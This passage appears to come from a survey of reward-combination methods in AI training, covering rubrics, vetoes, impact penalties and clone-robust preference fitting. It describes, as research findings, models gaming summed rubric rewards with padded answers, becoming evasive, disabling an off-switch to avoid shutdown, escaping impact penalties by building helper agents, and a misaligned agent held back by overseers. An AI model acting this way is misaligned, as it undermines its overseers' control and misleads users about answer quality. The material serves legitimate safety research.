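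Both parts of the transformation, subtracting a reference score and applying the log-sigmoid, mattered. In a test on helpfulness, subtracting the reference alone changed nothing, because it shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount. Applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of 0 did worse than using the raw scores.

The drawback is a weak training signal for qualities that already score above the reference. A small improvement adds about 49 times as much to the transformed sum at a score of −2 as it does at 4. If the reference is too low, training stops improving a quality while it is still poor. If the reference is too high, the transformation is almost linear, so it has little effect.

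### A threshold from economics

Maura-Rivero and colleagues based their transformation on the *Inada conditions*, which economists use to describe plausible utility functions. Applied to bread, the conditions require that more is always better, but that each extra piece adds less value than the one before. The value of an extra piece must approach zero as the amount of bread grows without limit, and become enormous as bread runs out. The logarithm is a standard function that meets these conditions.

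Their version has a threshold τ, above which a quality is satisfactory:

f(r) = b(r − τ) if r is at most τ

f(r) = [(r − τ + 1)^(1−g) − 1] / (1 − g) if r is above τ

The parameter b sets the penalty for scoring below the threshold τ, and g sets how quickly returns diminish above it. When g is 1, the second line becomes log(r − τ + 1). The function is linear below the threshold, so it doesn't meet the last Inada condition, but a larger b still makes failures count for more.

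The best settings in a small search were b = 2, g = 1 and τ = 0, with the transformation applied only to harmlessness. With these settings, response A scores 4 − 4 = 0 and response B scores higher, at 0.9 + log 1.9 = 1.54.

In tests on Gemma 2B, a small Google model, a larger language model compared the responses with those of a model trained on the plain sum. Leaving out ties, the transformed version won 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. Over half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, and counting each tie as half a win gives these results:

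| Version | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Full transformation (b = 2, g = 1) | 61% | 52% |
| No extra penalty (b = 1, g = 1) | 57% | 27% |
| No diminishing returns (b = 2, g = 0) | 57% | 59% |

Without the extra penalty, the model became very evasive. Without diminishing returns, it did slightly better on average than with the full transformation, so most of the benefit seems to come from doubling the penalty below the threshold. The experiment did not include a plain sum with a higher weight on harmlessness, which might have achieved some of the same gain. Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that the results are sensitive to the settings.

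Both transformations are nonlinear, but the transformed scores are still added across qualities, so an improvement in helpfulness adds the same amount whether the response is harmless or dangerous. The log-sigmoid limits how much one quality can make up for another, because a transformed score is never above 0. However helpful A becomes, its total can't exceed the −2.13 it gets for harmlessness. The logarithm in the Inada transformation has no upper limit. If we apply that transformation to both qualities, a helpfulness score of about 54 fully offsets a harmlessness score of −2.

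### When too much is as bad as too little

Diminishing returns still make more of a quality better. For some quantities, such as body temperature or the amount of caution in a medical answer, there is a right level, and overshooting it is as bad as falling short. Such objectives are called *homeostatic*. A simple form is

value = −(x₁ − target₁)² − (x₂ − target₂)²

If an animal needs 10 units each of food and water, a formula that penalizes missing either target might score 10 of each at 0, and 20 of one with none of the other at −200. Simply adding the amounts would rate the two equally. The penalty formula is also additive, since the penalty for too much food doesn't depend on water, but it gives the animal no reason to keep collecting food once it has 10 units.

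Roland Pihlakas and colleagues built benchmarks for objectives of this kind in 2024 and 2025. In the 2025 tests, called BioBlue, language models had to manage simple quantities over 100 steps, with ten runs per task. They usually kept a single quantity near its target but mostly failed with two, often by increasing one without limit and neglecting the other. The models were told the targets but not trained on a homeostatic reward, so the results show that describing a target may not be enough, but the tests didn't measure how well training on the formula would work.

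### The worst of several reward models

Taking the minimum score instead of the sum, as with reasoning steps, prevents a high score on one quality from making up for a low score on another. Developers have also tried taking the minimum across an *ensemble*, a set of reward models that all estimate the same quality. A response that exploits an error in one model might still get a low score from another.

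*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways to combine the scores of five reward models: the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation. The differences were usually small. The mean was at or near the top and the minimum was worse overall, although the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation were slightly ahead for small reward models that scored summaries. The mean's overall advantage over the minimum makes sense if the models are noisy measurements of one quality, because averaging cancels independent errors while the minimum uses only the lowest score.

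Taking the minimum also requires the reward models' scores to have a common zero. If one model's scores for a prompt are all 3 points higher than another's, the first model's score may never be the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a term to reward-model training that pushed the scores of the two responses in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

How much the reward models differed mattered more than the rule for combining them. Best-of-N selection with a single reward model chose a summary that beat one from the starting model 85.3% of the time. The win rate rose to 87.3% with the mean of five reward models that differed only in their final training, and to 90% when they also differed in their initial training on general text.

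No rule for combining reward models' scores helps when all the models make the same mistake. After training for helpfulness with an ensemble of reward models, about half of the responses contained lists, compared with about 8% in the human data. Summaries from models trained for quality doubled in length, while those from models trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble gave higher scores to outputs with these changes.

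### Checklists and easy points

For tasks without a checkable answer, many developers now use *rubrics*, which are lists of criteria for a response. A language model judges the response on each criterion, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the results. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues argue for such sums in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* because partial credit gives the model more to learn from than a single pass or fail.

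But criteria often have different roles. In its instructions for writing rubrics, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) defines an essential criterion as one whose omission invalidates the response, and an optional one as nice to have. In a weighted sum, a response that misses an essential criterion can still make up the lost points by meeting enough optional ones.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests how much this matters in medical training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the same criteria with different rules for combining them. A language model then scored the answers for *coverage*, using detailed criteria like those used in training, and for *appropriateness*, using separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an emergency referral is easy to find.

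| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter responses | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Same, but with only one group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

Training on the sum raised coverage but more than halved appropriateness. When told "My baby has a fever", the model wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria. Before training, the researchers had edited the starting model's answers to see how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

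Grouping removes much of this incentive. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, which the model meets independently with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. If the scores are added, a small increase in any of these probabilities raises the expected score by the same amount. If the model gets credit only for meeting all three, its chance of credit is the product of the probabilities. Raising the probability for the hard criterion then increases that chance by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 per unit, compared with 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for an easy one.

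The failure clauses cancel a group's credit under certain conditions, such as when a response delays urgent care. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the remaining loss of appropriateness to the sum across groups, where extra material can still earn points. That can't be the whole explanation, because the version with one group has no sum across groups and does no better. All-or-nothing credit also gives GRPO less to learn from. With a single group, about two thirds of the sets of sampled responses received identical rewards, which provide no training signal.

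All-or-nothing scoring may not be necessary, since giving partial credit within each group worked about as well. Training on summed scores isn't always harmful either. It lowered appropriateness less in science and dialogue than in medicine, and raised it by 16 points in creative and other writing.

### Vetoes and dependencies

A *veto* lets one failure cancel credit earned elsewhere. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the reward for a response about an image to zero if the response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. Otherwise the reward is a weighted sum. *V-Rubrics* (2026) cancels credit for both the answer and the rubric when a response makes a listed mistake. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safe agents, uses a narrower veto. Breaking a non-negotiable rule results in a penalty score on the dimension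 that the rule belongs to, but the other dimensions still count.

There is little evidence about vetoes on their own. Yu and colleagues' model beat one trained only on verifiable rewards by 0.8 to 1.7 points across three training sets. But their method also changed how criteria were checked and scaled, so the main comparison doesn't separate the veto's effect from the effects of those changes.

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, combined vetoes, diminishing returns and interaction terms, which let the value of one criterion depend on another. Using more than 10,000 rubrics, they improved a 30-billion-parameter model by an average of 5.2% on eight open-ended benchmarks. They also trained in stages and added rubrics against known forms of reward hacking, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the way they combined scores. A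 later test by other researchers, reported in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), also found gains on several open-ended benchmarks, but losses on two instruction-following tests.

The clearest comparison of a veto with a softer rule comes from Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*. They mark which criteria depend on others. For example, a response should get less credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong. If p is the judge's probability for the dependent criterion and q is the probability that its prerequisite holds, the adjusted probability is

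p × [q + (1 − q)λ]

where λ is the share of credit that survives if the prerequisite fails. With p = 0.9, q = 0.5 and λ = 0.2 for a strong dependency, credit for the evidence falls from 0.9 to 0.54. Setting λ to 1 gives back the ordinary sum, and setting it to 0 with yes-or-no judgements gives a hard veto on the dependent criterion.

Lv and colleagues trained two models with each rule and averaged their scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks:

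| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard veto | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Soft discount | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The hard veto did worse than ignoring the dependencies. A likely reason is that the judge makes mistakes, and with a hard veto, one wrong judgement can remove credit for several criteria that the response met. A soft discount limits this damage, but a person or another language model has to identify each rubric's dependencies and choose how strong they are.

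### Equal weights and unequal scales

Even when a sum is appropriate, equal weights don't guarantee that criteria count equally. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that score their confidence that a response meets a criterion. A criterion's *gain* is the difference between the average scores of responses that meet it and responses that don't. If one criterion has a gain of 30 and another a gain of 15, meeting the first adds twice as much to the reward. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the average gain was 22 and the standard deviation about 9, so such differences were common.

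Rescaling each criterion so that all gains were equal made the rankings worse when Fan and colleagues tried it, even though they used the correct labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have. The share of response groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Part of the reason is that a small gain often means the judge can't assess the criterion well, and dividing by that gain magnifies the judge's errors.

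Their alternative clips each criterion's score at a low and a high value estimated from the responses being compared. Differences between responses still count within those limits, but no criterion can dominate through an extreme score. Of the methods they compared, this one gave the most accurate rankings. As with the log-sigmoid, the drawback is that improvements beyond the upper limit add nothing to the total.

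*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) weights criteria using a model that psychologists use to score exams. The model estimates how difficult each criterion is to meet and how well that criterion separates good responses from bad ones. In the standard form of the model, the evidence about quality is still a weighted sum of the verdicts, with more weight on criteria that separate responses well. The method assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality. That could suit a rubric for clear writing, but not a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, because a response can be very helpful and still dangerous.

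## Impact penalties: adding up side effects

The scores in the previous section measured qualities that developers chose in advance, but an agent can also do damage that nobody thought to score. A robot that carries a box across a room may break a vase on the way, because its reward doesn't penalize breaking vases. Impact penalties discourage unnecessary changes in general, so developers don't have to list every kind of damage.

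Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, prefer a penalty to a strict rule against irreversible changes. Such a rule would stop a robot from making an omelette, because it has to break eggs. With a penalty, the robot would still make the omelette if the reward were large enough to outweigh the broken eggs, but it wouldn't walk through a vase to save a few seconds.

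### Counting lost options

In the usual form, the agent's reward at each step is

task reward − β × d(new state; baseline state)

where d measures how far the new state deviates from a baseline, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The weight β sets how much impact matters. Krakovna and colleagues showed that the main proposals for d are all weighted sums:

d = Σ wₓ × f(Vₓ(baseline state) − Vₓ(new state))

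Each x is a goal the agent might have later, Vₓ is how well it could achieve x from a given state, wₓ is a weight, and f turns each difference into a penalty.

In their own measure, *relative reachability*, each x is a state of the world, and Vₓ is 1 if the agent can still reach it and 0 if it can't. (A discounted version gives less than 1 to states that take longer to reach.) Every state has the same weight, 1 divided by the number of states, and f counts losses but ignores gains. The penalty is the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach.

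*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary goals. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed it for cases where the designer may have written the wrong reward and will want to correct it later. Each x is now a reward function, and Vₓ is the highest return the agent could get if it started pursuing that reward. The penalty adds up the absolute changes in Vₓ and divides the total by what the agent could have achieved by doing nothing. f counts gains as well as losses because an agent that avoids being switched off gains the ability to pursue many goals, and the penalty should discourage that too.

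The auxiliary goals don't have to include the goal the designer really wants. Turner and colleagues argue that the ability to achieve one goal is usually linked to the ability to achieve others. Spilled paint, for example, gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean factory floor.

### What the agent should be compared with

The result depends heavily on the baseline:

| Baseline | Point of comparison | Main problem |
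|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent started | The agent stops others from changing things |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | The penalty can miss delayed effects |

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the first problem with a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalized for changes from the starting state takes the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it.

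For the second problem, they put a vase on the belt and reward the agent for rescuing it before it falls off and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which is called *offsetting*. Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent this. It penalizes the agent once for the rescue and not for leaving the vase alone afterwards.

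Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices on small grids. Agents penalized with relative reachability or AUP stopped the sushi only under the starting-state baseline. Under the stepwise baseline, neither penalty led to offsetting. In a third grid, the agent could push a box into a corner, where it would be permanently stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it where it could still be moved back. Relative reachability and AUP both led to the longer route. An older measure, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state, led to the shorter one. Pushing the box in either direction made that state unreachable, so both routes got the maximum penalty.

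Turner and colleagues ran similar tests with 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. In the box task, five were enough to avoid the side effect. That is surprisingly few, which supports their claim that achieving different goals depends on many of the same things.

These were early tests in tiny worlds. For each grid, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on a measure of the designer's true preferences, which helped the penalties. A designer who had that measure for a real task could train on it directly. Exact relative reachability also requires checking every pair of states, so a world with a million states would need a trillion checks.

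Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline either. A self-driving car that does nothing on a winding road will crash, and the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car when the result is compared with that crash.

### Vases, colours and broken pieces

Krakovna and colleagues objected to the older measure because it gave the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for breaking a hundred, but only slightly larger. Their example with two vases has four states, because each vase is either intact or broken. Breaking one vase leaves two of the four states reachable, for a penalty of ½. Breaking the other leaves one, which raises the total to ¾, so the second vase adds half as much as the first.

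The same calculation with more vases gives a penalty of 1 − ½ᵏ for breaking k of them. The penalty is 0.5 for one vase, 0.999 for ten, and still less than 1 for a hundred. It therefore gives an agent that has already broken ten vases almost no reason to spare the rest. The penalty is a sum over states, but people care about vases, and each additional broken vase adds only half as much to the penalty as the one before.

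It also depends on how the designer describes each vase. Suppose the agent can paint an intact vase in any of m colours, and a broken vase has only one state. Breaking the vase then removes m of the m + 1 states, so the penalty is

m / (m + 1)

The penalty is 0.5 with one colour and 0.9 with nine, although the vase may be no more valuable. Describing the broken vase in more detail lowers the penalty. If the intact vase has one state but the agent can arrange the pieces in 99 ways, breaking it removes one state in 100, and the penalty is 0.01.

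Extra detail causes problems when it exists only while the vase is intact or only once it is broken. A lamp that the agent can switch on and off is harmless because it doubles both the number of states with an intact vase and the number with a broken one. The share lost stays the same.

This can rank side effects in the wrong order. Suppose a room contains a nine-colour vase and a worker, and the description of the worker records only whether they have a permanent injury. The vase has 10 possible states (nine colours, or broken) and the worker has two, so the room has 20. Injuring the worker makes 10 of these unreachable, while breaking the vase makes 18 unreachable. If the agent has to do one or the other, relative reachability favours injuring the worker.

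### Replacing states with goals

Random auxiliary goals don't solve this problem. Turner and colleagues drew a random score between 0 and 1 for every state, so these goals also depend on which states the description contains. If an agent can move freely among n states, the best score it can reach is n/(n + 1) on average. With a nine-colour vase, it can choose among ten states, so the average is 10/11. Breaking the vase leaves it one state and lowers the average to ½, a 45% fall. For a one-colour vase, the fall is 25%.

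These figures are exactly half the relative reachability penalties of 0.9 and 0.5, and this ratio holds for any number of colours. The calculation assumes many random goals and an agent patient enough that travel time hardly matters. So AUP with random goals can depend on the description just as much as a plain count of states does.

Goals that a designer chooses can do better. If each vase has its own goal, with a reward of 1 if that vase is intact, colours don't matter. The penalty for breaking k vases out of a hundred is then k/100, so breaking the hundredth adds as much as breaking the first. This is the same remedy as counting meals by flavour instead of by day. Krakovna and colleagues suggest keeping the states but giving each one a weight learned from human feedback. A state in which the worker is healthy could then count for much more than a state in which the vase is blue.

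Both remedies require some of the information about human values that an impact penalty was meant to do without. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that this is unavoidable. They describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for every kilogram of waste. Some reactions release harmless oxygen and others release poison. The penalty adds the two together, so the system may choose a reaction that makes less waste but more poison. Raising the weight on the penalty doesn't help, because it just makes the plant produce less or shut down.

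Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, reply that learning what counts as a large impact may still be easier than learning what is good. People who disagree about whether an invasion was right can agree that it changed a lot. Overestimating an impact is also fairly safe, since it only makes the agent more cautious. When people disagree about the size of an impact, Naiff and Goel suggest using the highest estimate instead of adding them up. This protects someone who is the only one to see a danger, but with enough people, somebody will probably object to almost anything. Naiff and Goel don't test these arguments.

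Another option is to describe the world in broad terms from the start. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) proposed listing billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices of the Shanghai stock exchange. A powerful AI system could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of them. In one version, the penalty is the largest change that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any complete combination of values for these facts.

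The largest change in probability is a worse measure of side effects than the sum of the changes. Suppose there are 100 unrelated yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false, and the AI makes one of them certainly true. Each complete combination of facts started with a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Half of the combinations double in probability and the rest fall to zero, so none changes by more than 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, and a penalty based on the largest change is almost zero. Adding up the sizes of the changes gives 1, half the highest possible total. Taking the maximum over single facts also works, since one fact's probability rises from 0.5 to 1. Armstrong and Levinstein offered their formula only as an example and said that softer versions might work too.

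### Ten small steps or one large one

The agent's return also adds up the penalties over time. Suppose it can finish a task in ten careful steps that each have an impact of 0.1, or in one drastic step with an impact of 0.9. The table compares these with a third plan of 1,000 tiny steps, ignoring discounting:

| Rule | Ten steps of 0.1 | One step of 0.9 | 1,000 steps of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.0 | 0.9 | 10 |
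| Largest step | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Sum of squares | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| Square of the sum | 1.00 | 0.81 | 100 |

Summing the impacts favours the drastic step over the 1,000 tiny ones. That is reasonable if the tiny impacts together do more damage, but not if the world easily recovers from each one. A limit of 0.2 on the impact of any one step rules out the drastic step but allows any number of tiny ones.

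Squaring the impact of each step, a *convex* penalty, also favours small steps, but it rewards the agent for dividing its actions. Nine steps of 0.1 incur a total penalty of 0.09, compared with 0.81 for a single step of 0.9, even if they leave the world in the same condition. Squaring the total impact instead removes this incentive, but the agent must then keep track of its impact so far, as it would under a fixed budget for the whole task.

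The choice of baseline also affects the sum. The inaction baseline penalizes a change at every step while it lasts. In a 20-step episode, a lasting change of 0.5 adds 10 to the total penalty if the agent makes it at the first step, but only 0.5 if the agent waits until the last. This gives the agent an incentive to delay actions with lasting effects. The stepwise baseline penalizes each change only once, but it handles delayed effects poorly.

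Turner and colleagues give an example in which someone will switch the agent off unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. One auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With their usual discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250. The agent secures this value if it disables the switch at the first step. If it waits a step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so it loses only one step's worth of value. The penalty for disabling the switch immediately is therefore 1 instead of 250.

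Making each step half as long would halve this penalty without making the agent's behaviour any less dangerous. In the experiment, the version of AUP that compared single steps failed this test, as Turner and colleagues had expected.

The solution is to compare the two cases over several steps, assuming the agent does nothing more in either. An agent that has disabled the switch then stays on, while one that hasn't gets switched off, so the penalty is large. But Lindner and colleagues point out that this makes a safe jump look like an accident, because the comparison assumes that the agent does nothing to prepare for landing.

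### When undoing an effect is good

An agent should sometimes offset its own effects. Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline and a comparison over several steps, the robot is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door behind it doesn't cancel that penalty. If the penalty counts absolute changes, as in AUP, closing the door adds another penalty, because it saves a vase that would otherwise have broken.

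A penalty of this kind adds up gross impact, so undoing a change adds to the total instead of reducing it. Charlie Griffin and colleagues proposed a net version in 2022, which Naiff and Goel describe. In that version, the penalty rises when the agent moves further from the baseline and falls when it moves closer. If opening the door adds 0.5 and closing it subtracts 0.5, the total is zero.

These penalties are differences of potentials, like the marathon runner's progress bonuses, so apart from discounting, they add up to the distance from the baseline at the end, however many steps the agent takes. But harm that the agent repairs before the end adds nothing to the total, and if the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, putting the rescued vase back on the belt again reduces the penalty.

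Lindner and colleagues argue that an agent should be free to undo the side effects of doing its task, but not the results the task was for. They believe nobody has found a baseline that achieves this in general. For tasks with a clear goal state, they suggest using a causal model to identify what follows from reaching the goal, and protecting only those results from being undone.

### Why a small change in weight can be dangerous

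Since the penalty is subtracted from the reward, the designer has to choose its weight. An obvious method is to start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the agent could go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. In their example, the designer lowers the weight a million times without any effect, then skips the whole safe range in a single step.

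Smaller steps don't always help, because there may be no safe range. Suppose an agent has three plans:

| Plan | Task reward | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 4 | 3 |
| Drastic | 10 | 6 |

The careful plan beats doing nothing only if the weight is below 4/3, or 1.33, while the drastic plan beats it at any weight below 10/6, or 1.67. As the designer lowers the weight below 1.67, the agent switches from doing nothing to the drastic plan, and it never chooses the careful plan. This happens because the drastic plan offers more reward per unit of impact.

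Diminishing returns on the task reward can fix this. Armstrong and Levinstein recommend a task reward with an upper limit that isn't hard to approach. If the limit in the example is 5, the drastic plan earns only 1 more than the careful one, and the agent chooses the careful plan at any weight between 0.33 and 1.33. Squaring the total impact also works, with a safe range from 0.22 to 0.44. In both cases, the designer still has to find the safe range.

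A fixed impact budget is simpler. If the agent must keep its impact to 3 or less, it chooses the careful plan. But the limit has to apply to the actual impact, not the average. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between doing nothing and the drastic plan has an average impact of 3 and an average reward of 5, so it would meet an average limit and get more reward on average than with the careful plan. A budget also gives the agent no reason to cause less damage than it allows, and the designer has to know how much impact is too much.

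In Turner and colleagues' grids, dividing the penalty by what the agent could achieve by doing nothing gives the penalty's weight a natural scale. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't achieve any auxiliary goal, so the scaled penalty is 1. The task reward is also 1, so the agent never reaches the goal if the weight is above 1. Turner and colleagues used a weight of 0.67. The scaling makes it easier to choose a starting weight, but it doesn't guarantee that a careful plan will come before a drastic one.

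### Ranking objectives and adjusting the weight

Multi-objective methods avoid the weight by keeping reward and impact as separate numbers. Peter Vamplew and colleagues proposed this approach for low-impact agents in 2021. One option is to rank the objectives, so that the second matters only when policies tie on the first. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that provably converge to the best policies under such a ranking and shows how to use them for safety constraints.

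Strictly ranking reward and impact doesn't work in the three-plan example. If low impact comes first, the agent does nothing, and if the task comes first, it chooses the drastic plan. The agent chooses the careful plan if the first objective is only to keep impact at or below 3 and the second is to maximise reward, but that limit is an impact budget, so the problem of setting the budget remains.

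A more recent method keeps the weighted sum but adjusts its weight while the agent is working. In Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the penalty has the same form as in AUP, except that it replaces the auxiliary goals with *overseers*. These can be smaller language models, simple safety checks or anything else that gives an action a score. The penalty for an action is the sum, over overseers, of the absolute difference between its score and the score of a cautious default, such as doing nothing. After each action, the weight λ changes by

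η × (loss − α)

where the loss is between 0 and 1 and measures how bad the outcome was, α is the average loss that the user will accept, and η sets how fast the weight changes. If α is 0.05, a full violation raises the weight by 0.95η and a harmless action lowers it by 0.05η. It therefore takes 19 harmless actions to cancel the effect of one violation.

Overman and Bayati proved that the average loss converges to at most α, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The main condition is that the default action is safe. They tested the method on a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of software engineering tasks, where weaker overseers constrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent. In MACHIAVELLI, a set of games that track unethical behaviour, the method greatly reduced violations while preserving the game reward. Violation rates were close to the targets in both tests.

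This removes the need to choose a weight in advance, at least for frequent, minor harms. But the weight rises only after something has gone wrong, which is too late if the harm is catastrophic. The method also can't make the agent choose a plan that no weight would favour. If the agent faced the three plans above repeatedly, and only the drastic one counted as a violation, it would switch between doing nothing and the drastic plan. With α at 0.05, it would choose the drastic plan about one time in 20 and never choose the careful one.

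The sum over overseers also has to make sense. If two overseers always give the same scores, the penalty counts their shared concern twice. Only the size of the difference counts, so an unusually good score for an action raises the penalty as much as an equally unusual bad one.

### Many agents with a small impact each

Limiting each agent's impact doesn't limit their combined impact. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that a series of low-impact AI systems could together have a large impact. Suppose a lake can lose 50 units of water a day without drying up, and 100 agents each take one unit a day. If any one agent stopped, the others would still empty the lake, so each agent's impact is tiny when measured against what would have happened without it. Adding up these impacts gives a tiny total, although the agents together have emptied the lake.

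Actions by different agents can also have a large effect together when each would have little effect alone. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using this on purpose. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser could deflect it, but a low-impact AI wouldn't aim the laser because saving the Earth is a very large impact. So the designers build two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice works out the horizontal coordinate for aiming the laser, and Bob works out the vertical one. Each is built to consider only worlds where the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses, so giving the correct coordinate has hardly any impact. Both AIs are actually switched on, so the laser hits the asteroid.

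*high impact from low impact continued*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a serious flaw in this plan. Alice could build a robot that gives her coordinate if Bob is off and does something else if Bob is on. Her penalty covers only the first case, so nothing makes the second one safe. Armstrong and Levinstein had already noted that the plan fails if the two AIs can move and notice each other, since each then has to explain away evidence that the other is active.

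To prevent unwanted joint effects, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making the AIs indifferent to one another's existence and outputs, which they call a patch for one problem and not a general solution. This indifference could stop AIs from planning a large impact together, but it wouldn't save the lake, because an agent that ignored the other 99 would see itself taking one harmless unit from a full lake. The designer has to measure the damage against a world in which none of the 100 agents acts, and then divide a shared budget among them.

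A fixed budget for each agent would also fail if agents could create more agents. Naiff and Goel discuss this problem for measures such as AUP, which are based on what the agent itself can achieve. If the penalty discourages an agent from gaining power, it can build a second agent that gains the power instead, as long as the first agent doesn't control it. The penalty still discourages losses of ability, because a second agent that gets in the first one's way reduces what the first can achieve. Measures based on the state of the world, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's list of facts, don't have this loophole, since a change to the air pressure in Dhaka counts whichever agent causes it.

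## Near-duplicate responses in training

Near-duplicate responses can distort sums at two points in training. Preference data may contain many near-copies of one response, which affects the scores that developers fit to people's choices. And when a model samples several answers to one problem, ordinary training rewards a repeat of a correct answer as much as a new solution.

### A copy that changes the winner

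Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B, so A ranks first. Now add B′, a copy of B with a typo that everyone notices. A beats each of the other two 60% of the time, so its Borda score (average win rate) is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats B′, so its Borda score is 0.7. The fitted Bradley–Terry scores rank the responses in the same order as the Borda scores, so B now ranks first.

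Voting theorists call a rule *independent of clones* if adding copies of a candidate can't have this kind of effect. Nicolaus Tideman introduced the condition in 1987, and Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapted it to reward models. Exact copies are easy to handle, because developers can merge their data before fitting. But language models rarely write the same text twice, so near-copies are the harder problem.

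The adapted condition, *robustness to approximate clones*, uses a distance between responses, such as the distance between their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). A method is robust if, for any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one changes every existing score by at most δ and gives the new response a score within δ of the original's. The condition applies only to representative data, where the observed win rates match those in the whole population. It is stricter than Tideman's condition, which concerns only the choice of winner.

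Standard fitting fails this test even with an exact copy. In Procaccia and colleagues' proof, 40% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another 30% rank them C, A, B, and the rest rank them B, C, A. They choose with the probabilities in the Bradley–Terry formula, so they sometimes pick the response they value less. Overall, A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time, and C beats A 55% of the time. The table gives average win rates, where a response wins half of its comparisons with itself or its copy:

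| Response | No copy | Copy of C added | Copy added, C's weight shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.530 | 0.510 | 0.530 |
| B | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.470 | 0.478 | 0.470 |

The second copy of C helps B, which usually beats C, and hurts A, which usually loses to C, so B overtakes A. Someone who wanted B to win could add copies of C.

### Giving similar responses less weight

The last column of the table shows the idea behind the remedy. If C and its copy share the weight that C had alone, the scores return to their original values.

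To handle near-copies, Procaccia and colleagues give each response a weight equal to the share of all possible responses that lie closer to it than to any other response in the data. The fitting formula multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses. Suppose the possible responses fill a square with sides of 1, and the data contain three of its corners, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a response 0.1 away from the third corner, that corner and the new response have a combined weight of 0.42, and the other two corners have weights of 0.34 and 0.24. When the responses are evenly spread, all the weights are equal and the method matches standard fitting.

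Procaccia and colleagues proved that this method is robust if each annotator's utility changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance. Their bound on the change in scores shrinks with the square root of the distance, so cutting the distance between a copy and the original to a quarter halves the bound.

The guarantee doesn't cover the example with the typo. If B and B′ share their weight equally, B still leads A by 0.575 to 0.55. The proof assumes that people choose almost at random between responses of almost equal value, but here everyone prefers B to B′. If they chose between those two at random, A would win even without the weights. Even with the weights, a small difference can therefore change the winner if annotators notice it every time.

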